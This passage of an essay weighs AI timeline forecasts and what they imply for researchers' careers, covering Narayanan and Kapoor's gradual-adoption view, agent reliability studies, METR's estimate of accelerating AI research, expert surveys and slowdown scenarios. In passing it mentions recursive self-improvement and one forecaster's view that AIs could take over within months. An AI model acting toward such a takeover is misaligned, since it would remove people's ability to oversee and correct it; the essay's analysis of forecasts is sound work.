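80,000 Hours offers a rougher rule based on age. People under 24 should typically build career capital, people over 30 should use the skills they have, and those in between could do either. It recommends planning over 4 to 15 years because, even if AGI arrives in 3 to 5 years, it expects unusually good opportunities to continue for another 1 to 10 years while AI spreads. Advocates of the short view mostly assume instead that people can achieve little after AGI arrives.

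The same guide says that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably a good deal. By the formula in the previous section, a year of training that produces nothing else breaks even when H / (H − 1) = 1.3, or when H is about four years and four months. The claim therefore holds for nearly all of the guide's range and narrowly fails at the bottom. It fails clearly if AGI arrives in three years and people's useful years end that day.

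### Whether the range survives the evidence of late 2026

Forecasts changed between Ord's essay and his July interview. In March, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from about 1 year to more than 25. By July, as Ord told 80,000 Hours, it ran from nine months to 14 years. The upper end is still almost 20 times the lower end, which Ord takes as a sign of great uncertainty. But the upper end has also fallen by more than ten years, which matters to someone planning a forty-year career.

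In July, Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and moved his expected date for AGI about a year earlier. He did so because useful AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected and Anthropic had reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research. He quoted Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, who wrote in March that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends." Wiblin agreed but still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

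He had four reasons for keeping the later dates. Nobody knows how broad an AI system's skills must be before it can improve itself without people. Current models may lack some crucial ability, such as original insight or learning from few examples. Training on tasks with checkable answers may do little to improve models at messier work. And even if AI replaces a company's researchers, a shortage of computer chips for experiments may hold back progress.

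The messy work worried him most. Andon Labs had put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The model running the café hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish permits, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Those results are from the first half of 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

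Mathematics has changed most visibly. By July an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ord was impressed, while Wiblin noted that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't come. AI systems have since solved famous open problems, which makes it much less plausible that AI can only find results people had overlooked.

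Ord had partly anticipated this evidence. He had imagined a machine that could settle any mathematical statement in a microsecond, and argued that mathematicians would still have to decide which statements were interesting and invent new theories. More generally, he thinks AI keeps mastering what looked like the last difficult skill, then another appears, and nobody knows how many are left. This fairly describes the history of AI in chess, Go and language. But it is compatible with almost any new success, so a forecaster who uses it should say in advance which achievement would count as evidence that few skills remain.

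Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, or odds of one to four. If the events of autumn 2026 were twice as likely in a world where it comes that soon as in a world where it doesn't, the odds become two to four and the chance rises to 33%. If they were four times as likely, the chance rises to 50%. They would have to be 36 times as likely to raise it to 90%.

Multiplying the odds of arrival within five years by two or even four seems defensible, given that prominent forecasters had moved their dates earlier by November, but multiplying them by 36 doesn't. People who expected a long wait for AI that can run a business never said that it would be bad at proofs. So the range should probably stay broad, with much more of the probability in the next five years than Ord gave it in March. A researcher could treat a 20% chance of early arrival as a risk to insure against,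 but a 33% to 50% chance needs its own plan. A graduate student who was close to the break-even point in Todd's argument may well have crossed it.

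## The view that researchers should plan for gradual change

A graduate student might accept that super-human AI could arrive within five years and still doubt that it would quickly change what researchers do. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who leads a team that evaluates AI agents, defended a similar position in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul on 9 July 2026. He thinks AI will take decades to transform research and most other skilled work, and that now is an unusually good time to build skills.

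Narayanan was applying a framework that he and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes major ones, and Narayanan compares AI in scale to the industrial revolution. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, to which the lessons of earlier technologies don't apply.

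### From capability to adaptation

Narayanan divides the path from a technical advance to its effects on society into four stages, which he illustrates with software:

1. Capability: language models get better at writing code.
2. Product: companies build coding agents, which turn that ability into something a programmer can use.
3. Early adoption: programmers learn to use the agents well. Many began by accepting more or less whatever the model wrote, and have since developed more careful methods.
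4. Adaptation: organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology.

He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has hardly started, even in software. He guesses that if agents could write huge programs without bugs, adaptation might involve each team having its own program, since billions of people would no longer need to share one. Software companies might then have little left to do.

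His main precedent is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric one and left everything else alone, which didn't work well. The large gains came when they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and so arrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers, and the whole transition took about 40 years.

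One precedent can't show that AI will take as long. A research group can start using a new model in an afternoon, without rebuilding anything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that companies can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but point out that people may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. At the World Bank, Narayanan contrasted the claim that 40% of American adults use generative AI with an estimate that it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

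Those figures are now old, but the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still found in November that people were taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable". However, Narayanan himself describes AI research and software as the fields changing first, so forty years may be a poor guide for researchers in a machine-learning laboratory, even if it is a fair one for hospitals and universities.

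### Deciding, executing and delivering

Even in software, engineers still have plenty to do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, explain this by describing much skilled work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". An engineer decides what to build, which includes finding out what customers need, and then executes by writing and debugging the code. Delivering means testing the code, fitting it into the customer's systems, maintaining it and being accountable for it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) also cites the essay's point that deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code and the business.

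AI mainly speeds up the middle layer, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. When p is one third, coding ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.43 times faster, and even instantaneous coding would make it only 1.5 times faster. Narayanan also thinks the other two layers are growing as coding gets easier, which could make the gain smaller still.

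The answer depends heavily on p. If AI could do 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job would go about nine times faster. So Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason for p to stay low, and they say that better models alone won't overcome the resistance of the outer layers. In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the work they can't specify precisely, such as figuring out what to do next, because they will be reluctant to trust AI with unknown unknowns.

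In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI can learn everything people do. Theahura sees no reason why it couldn't, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings. This seems a decent reply about deciding, which is at least partly a skill. It works less well for delivering, which involves being accountable, because accountability depends on who takes the blame. A clinical researcher signs for a trial because the law and the hospital require a person to do so, and that requirement stays until they change it, even if models improve.

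Faster work also doesn't have to mean fewer workers. Narayanan says each generation of programming tools made engineers nearly ten times more productive, yet employment in software grew roughly 10,000-fold because people wanted so much more code. Translators have mostly kept their jobs too, although machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. This pattern probably applies only partly to academic research, since governments and universities fix most of its budget in advance. If a result costs a tenth as much, a funding agency may ask for ten times as many results or spend the money on computing.

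### Accuracy and reliability

Narayanan also suspected that people who were deploying AI without much success knew something about its practical limits that the AI industry didn't. Two agents could both score 70% on an ordinary benchmark. If one always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, an employer can hand those tasks over to it. If the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything it does.

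Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the difference. They ran each task five times and scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would score 0.16 over many runs. They also measured robustness, for instance by rewording the instructions or making tools fail, and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They reported safety, or how bad the failures are, separately.

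They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, according to Narayanan's summary. Most of that gain was in customer service, with hardly any on the more open-ended assistant tasks. The newer models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but they were not much more consistent, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

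The study used only two benchmarks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best. The finding also describes agents that still fail fairly often, and the gap can't last if accuracy keeps rising. An agent with 90% average accuracy must score at least 0.64 for consistency, however its failures are spread, and one with 99% must score at least 0.96.

Narayanan thinks an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and working without supervision. He therefore expects agents that collaborate with people to do better than agents that replace them. This offers researchers only limited reassurance. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant even if it should not work unsupervised. A professor with several such assistants might hire fewer students.

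### Self-improvement and superintelligence

Many people expect recursive self-improvement to remove these obstacles. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but says the term covers very different achievements. In a weak version, a model proposes changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He regards this as an elaborate way of tuning settings. A much stronger version would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas go into AI. He expects progress soon on speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, and much slower progress on abilities that are hard to test.

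He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four dimensions, none of which implies another. He thinks today's models could already transform the economy, given a couple of decades for companies to make them reliable and connect them to existing systems, and for regulations to change. Superintelligence faces limits outside the laboratory. The cancer cures people expect from it would still need testing, which often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Even a superintelligence could not predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this.

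Part of this disagreement is about what "super-human AI" means. Clinical trials limit how soon AI can cure cancer, but AI could still be better than every oncologist at designing treatments, which is closer to what most forecasters mean by the term. Self-improvement could also make superintelligence more likely without guaranteeing it. An increase in probability from 10% to 60%, for example, would be enough to change most people's plans.

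Narayanan also argues that human performance depends mostly on learning and tools, much less on biology. A visitor from the ancient world would find modern people superintelligent, although human brains have not changed. He sees AI as another tool, so the relevant contest is between people using AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win it. But they can win only while their contribution outweighs the delays and mistakes they introduce, and he gives no strong reason to think it always will.

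He allows for a discontinuity that would break the framework, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. But he also told the ICML audience that nothing an AI company does in a laboratory will put everyone out of work, which is hard to reconcile with that unless he means that the job losses would still take years. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved, and they say elsewhere that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong. They don't estimate the probability that they are wrong, so anyone who adopts their view has to do so before deciding how much to prepare for that possibility.

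### What Narayanan tells researchers to learn

Narayanan argues that if AI amplifies what people can do, the sensible plan is to learn things that complement it, including judgement, taste and knowledge of a particular domain. He also warns that people who rush to build wealth instead may miss the best years for learning. He uses time that AI saves him to spend about ten hours a week on new topics and new ways of working with AI. If he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he takes it as a sign that he has handed too much of his work to AI.

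Narayanan tries to master a task himself before using AI for it, because otherwise he would lose the little skill he has and depend on AI even more. He also avoids treating agents as black boxes. Sohl-Dickstein rarely reads the code behind the plots that Claude makes for him, which is roughly what Narayanan warns against. Learning to make plots by hand is a poor use of time if superhuman AI is two to five years away, but the habit of checking the code may be valuable if it is twenty years away.

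Narayanan expects research effort to shift from building things to evaluating them. He compares this to the move from rowing boats to engine-powered ships, whose crews mostly decide where to go and how to get there. He suggests, off the top of his head, that about half the papers at a machine-learning conference could be on evaluation. He opposes automating peer review because that would give AI control over the direction of research. He also expects new jobs for people who work out what an AI system's solution means, because he thinks human understanding is central to why people do science.

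Gradual change would still greatly affect a young researcher. If adaptation takes a couple of decades, a doctoral student who is 25 in 2026 will be about 45 by the end of it, and will have spent most of their career so far in jobs that kept changing. Narayanan's advice suits that student better than a plan to master one technical procedure, because he expects AI to take over that kind of task.

### Mathematics after the keynote

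Narayanan based part of his argument on AI's weakness in creative work. He said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries, with a few possible exceptions such as the Erdős problems. He suggested that people build ideas from a small stock of reusable concepts and come to understand a problem better while working on it, for example by sleeping on it, which current models can't do.

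Two months later OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Hundreds of further results had followed by mid-October, according to *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026). Narayanan had presented his ideas about creativity as hypotheses and asked for evidence, and the evidence went against them, at least in mathematics. Either models can do what he thought they couldn't, or proving great theorems doesn't require it.

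The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI credits the solution to mathematicians and AI models working together, so some of the creativity may have been human. But it is hard to believe that human creativity alone explains hundreds of results.

A better reply is that a computer can check a proof, but most research can't be checked that way. Narayanan had predicted that AI would do any precisely specified task, and a Millennium Problem is about as precisely specified as a task can be. But he had also called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". The proofs suggest that AI can produce whatever creativity a problem requires by searching for answers that can be checked. If so, it is more useful to divide problems by whether their answers can be checked than by whether they require creativity, since both checkable and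 uncheckable problems can require it.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe giving agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

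Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred the approach they would have taken themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge these limitations and that their known views could have influenced the study. A developer could probably fix some of the failures, such as ignoring a page limit, in a few months. Giving up too early on a good idea looks harder to fix, but the agents' failures may come partly from the software around the model.

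Their other reply is that deployment can lag behind capability. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published two months after the first big proof, repeated that human and organisational change will set the pace, and announced a non-profit laboratory to study the bottlenecks.

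That reply holds up well for medicine and for the economy as a whole. It barely applies to mathematics, because a proof needs no clinical trial, factory or customer. Once a proof exists, the discovery is complete, and another mathematician's five-year project on the same question may be over.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about people who say they will reconsider when AI does some dramatic thing, then pick a different thing once AI has done it. This criticism partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they call their own thesis almost tautological. But they have also made predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to a commenter in the forum discussion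 *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

The test on unpublished papers is probably the most useful of these for researchers, and Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat it regularly. If the original authors start accepting the agents' papers, researchers who have been planning for gradual change would have reason to shorten their plans.

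## How likely is super-human AI within a working life?

In spring 2026 a panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. In November the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. A few people still think AGI is almost impossible within the next several years. These forecasts are about somewhat different events, and the forecasters didn't all have the same evidence, but much of the gap looks like real disagreement.

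### The speed of progress at Anthropic

Several forecasters changed their dates in November because of one measurement. Staff from METR, whose record of task lengths Sohl-Dickstein relied on, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

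The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives an estimate of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

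Outsiders can't check the rest. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

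So readers have to trust METR on a good deal. One reason to do so is that METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Suppose that in October 2025 someone thought AGI needed another 12 years of progress at the old pace. If the pace has doubled, and the new pace lasts and applies to the whole field, the wait falls to six years. At 1.3 times the old pace it would be about nine years, and at 3 times it would be four. These figures assume that scores on well-specified tasks measure the kind of progress AGI needs, and METR is unsure how those scores relate to broader real-world ability.

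### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain. The share matters because a speed-up from AI could lead to recursive self-improvement, while one from hiring or spending would last only as long as the company could keep increasing them.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In her model, capability grows at a rate s from better methods plus a rate c from more computing power for training. If the total doubles while c stays the same, s has to rise to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old value. That is 3 times if methods and computing power used to contribute equally, and 2.5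 times if methods contributed twice as much.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra estimates that labour must become 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls.

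Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but has since become doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. His figures are consistent with research speed growing as the square root of the number of researchers, since firing 98% leaves one researcher in fifty and the square root of 50 is about 7. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

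OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12% faster. This is decent evidence against the poll figure of 12, but it comes from a different company and leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

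Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. If experimental computing grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model predicts overall progress at 1.24 times the usual rate with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing, so Tadepalli expects the extra computing to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

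This seems a stronger objection to METR's 80% than to its finding that progress has sped up. If the objection is right, progress may stay fast for a while without speeding up further.

### Why the AI Futures Project expects an AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given only a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

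They start by converting METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. (Raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives 1.74, which is one way to get there.) They then extend several trends:

| What they extend | Assumption | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to test | Progress keeps its recent pace but doesn't accelerate | July or September 2027 |
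| The speed-up that staff report | It keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | Each point keeps adding more than the one before | July or December 2027 |

They also use a toy model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements can lead to further improvements without more chips. The superhuman researcher would then arrive in 2027, but the model assumes much of what sceptics dispute.

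Their most elaborate method uses a simulation of how automation changes the pace of research. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to anchor this method to how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. For example, if engineers worked three times as fast with AI and the remainder doubled every six months, they would work five times as fast after six months and nine times as fast after a year. The model projects this growth until AI can replace the engineers, then simulates what happens to research.

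In November they ran the simulation with many settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times that month. In half of those runs, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. The predicted dates were later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than was typical of the runs selected on the November figure alone.

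The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use data from one company, and several use METR's estimate or the staff polls. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the simulation had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%. Filtering the runs selects the few that fit, but keeps the structure of a model that had just forecast badly. Lifland and colleagues say they haven't worked out why the model was wrong, and that they published quickly and may have made errors.

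Other forecasters who expect fast progress are a little more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

### From AI research to every other field

A historian or a chemist might not lose much work to an AI that was superhuman only at AI research. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call this top-expert-dominating AI, and their definition matches the usual one of super-human AI. They expect AI that is superhuman at AI research to come first, probably not before 2027, so they must think the broader AI could follow within months.

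METR's assessment does not directly support that step. Tadepalli points out that it covers the automation of AI research, and that people with long timelines mostly doubt such automation would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else. An AI researcher can test an idea on a computer and see the result the same day. To become a better clinician or diplomat, an AI system may need data that nobody has collected, and collecting it could take years.

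Kokotajlo gives a partial answer in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He says the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is that AI needs far more data than people to learn something. He thinks this matters less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. A superhuman AI researcher might then find ways for AI to learn from less data. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it would take months rather than a decade. For researchers outside AI, most of the disagreement over dates is about this step.

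### What larger groups of experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. As *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains, the system had to satisfy two conditions:

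- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Asked when this would happen if it did, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

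The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On a straight line between the last two, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, which is only roughly right.)

On average, experts on the same panel gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, which the institute's scale ranks as a technology of the millennium. That is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the 35% is an average and the 20% is a median, and a few very high answers can pull up an average much more than a median. Still, many of these experts seem to think that AI could change civilisation before it meets a demanding definition of AGI.

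An older survey had similar dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, review the survey of AI researchers that the group AI Impacts ran in 2023. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. They also find that prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power, give central estimates in the 2030s. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it.)

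### A forecast of almost no chance

In October 2025, one sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%. Their definition of AGI requires a system to learn from as few examples as a person does, and to match people's reliability, adaptability and creativity. The sceptic thinks making language models larger can't produce AGI, because benchmarks mostly reward memorised patterns and the models do poorly at practical work. In their view, AGI would need a new approach, and seven years is too short to discover one and build a working system from it.

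A reader replied that in 2018 language models were little more than a paper or two, and that seven years later they could pass almost any written exam. The sceptic answered that they still weren't AGI. That is true, but the fact that one new approach didn't reach AGI in seven years is weak evidence that the next one has less than a one in a thousand chance.

Some of the evidence has also changed. The sceptic noted that nobody had got a novel scientific discovery out of a language model, and less than a year later AI agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem. But a forecaster who started with a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 would raise it only to about 2%, even if the events of 2026 were 20 times as likely in a world with AGI by then as in one without it. Almost no evidence would convince such a forecaster, so a starting figure that low needs a very strong argument, and doubts about the current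 method are not enough to justify it.

### Where the spread comes from

Forecasts can vary greatly depending on the definition used. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but deployment alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Some respondents probably thought about the two questions differently. Even with the same definition, changing how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

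However, definitions don't explain why the AI Futures Project's forecast is so much earlier than that of the experts on the institute's panel. The project's target is harder, since its top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best human experts, whereas the panel's AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile. Experts may still argue about whether AGI exists after it has arrived, so the panel's conditions on cost and majority agreement could explain a few years of the difference, but hardly twenty.

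The panel also answered before the METR assessment and the big mathematical proofs. Forecasts can change quickly. The 2023 survey's median was 13 years earlier than the previous year's, and Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who in March had found timelines of one to four years consistent with the trends, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. But when the institute repeated a question about AI's impact to its panel after nine months, 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale. A new survey would probably give earlier dates, though a median as early as 2030 would be surprising.

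Much disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. These people disagree about how the world works, especially about how quickly AI that automates AI research would become good at everything else, so asking more precise questions won't resolve their differences.

### Researchers aged 27, 45 and 60

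Three researchers who are 27, 45 and 60 in 2026 and retire at 67 will do so in 2066, 2048 and 2033. If the median arrival date is 2038, as in Ord's forecast, super-human AI will more likely than not arrive before the two younger ones retire. If the median is 2050, or 2057 after allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives, this is true only of the 27-year-old.

Straight lines between the published figures give rough chances of arrival before each of them retires:

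| Age in 2026 | Retires | Expert panel | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 2066 | 60% | at least 62% |
| 45 | 2048 | 36% | at least 54% |
| 60 | 2033 | 11% | 29% |

Ord's figures for 2048 and 2066 are minimums. They come from a straight line between 2038 and his 90% point in 2126, which puts too little of the probability in the early years because the yearly chance presumably falls after 2038. The columns also describe different events, as Ord was forecasting transformative AI.

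Under both forecasts, super-human AI will probably arrive before the 27-year-old retires, but the likely timing within the career differs widely. The chance of arrival reaches 50% when this researcher is 39 on Ord's figures and about 58 on the panel's. At 39 a scientist may have just started running a laboratory, while at 58 most of the career is over. Knowing that super-human AI will probably come before retirement is therefore not enough for a young researcher to plan a career.

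The 45-year-old has close to even odds of seeing super-human AI within their working life. Whether the estimate falls above or below 50% matters little, because even a 36% chance is large enough to affect plans for the next twenty years.

The choice of forecaster matters more than anything else in the calculation for the 60-year-old, who could reasonably ignore the prospect under the panel's forecast but not under Kokotajlo's. Even Kokotajlo's March figures, which predate the METR assessment, imply a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033.

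### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI down. The institute's question didn't rule out a deliberate slowdown or halt, so its panel's answers should already allow for some chance of one. A researcher who plans with the AI Futures Project's faster dates has to allow for that chance separately.

Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports the results of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, whether voluntary or required by the US government, would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more. Adding the panel's forecast of delays to the AI Futures Project's dates makes the median seven to nine months later.

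A delay can matter more than that shift suggests, because the median barely depends on how long the longest delays are. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of super-human AI by the end of 2030 without a slowdown. If super-human AI came after 2030 in all of the 19% of cases with a long delay, the chance would fall to 0.81 × 60%, or about 49%. That figure would be the same whether those delays lasted five years or thirty, though the difference would matter a great deal to a young researcher.

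Oscar assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is coming soon or late, but its likelihood may depend on the timing. Rapid progress frightens people, which could make a slowdown more likely. Lifland and colleagues, for example, responded to METR's findings by calling for a pause. But there may not be enough time to negotiate a treaty if super-human AI is only a year away.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, is the most detailed account of a long delay. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent runaway self-improvement, make AI research transparent and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that checking compliance is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The team presents the plan as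 a proposal and gives a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen.

Plan A would do less to protect careers than its title suggests. It delays superintelligence until 2040, but the pause comes in the mid-2030s, once AI has reached the level of top experts. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the rest receive a dividend from the AI economy. The 27-year-old would be 37 or 38 by then, and the 45-year-old 55 or 56. The 60-year-old would already have retired, and might gain the most relative to the working years they had left, because they could finish a career that would otherwise have been cut short around 2028.

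A pause could also end suddenly. If companies kept building data centres during the pause and the agreement then collapsed, they would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and progress would be faster than if they had never stopped. To prevent this, Plan A requires countries to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. Without such a provision, a researcher who began a ten-year project because of a treaty would be relying on the treaty to last all ten years.

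## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

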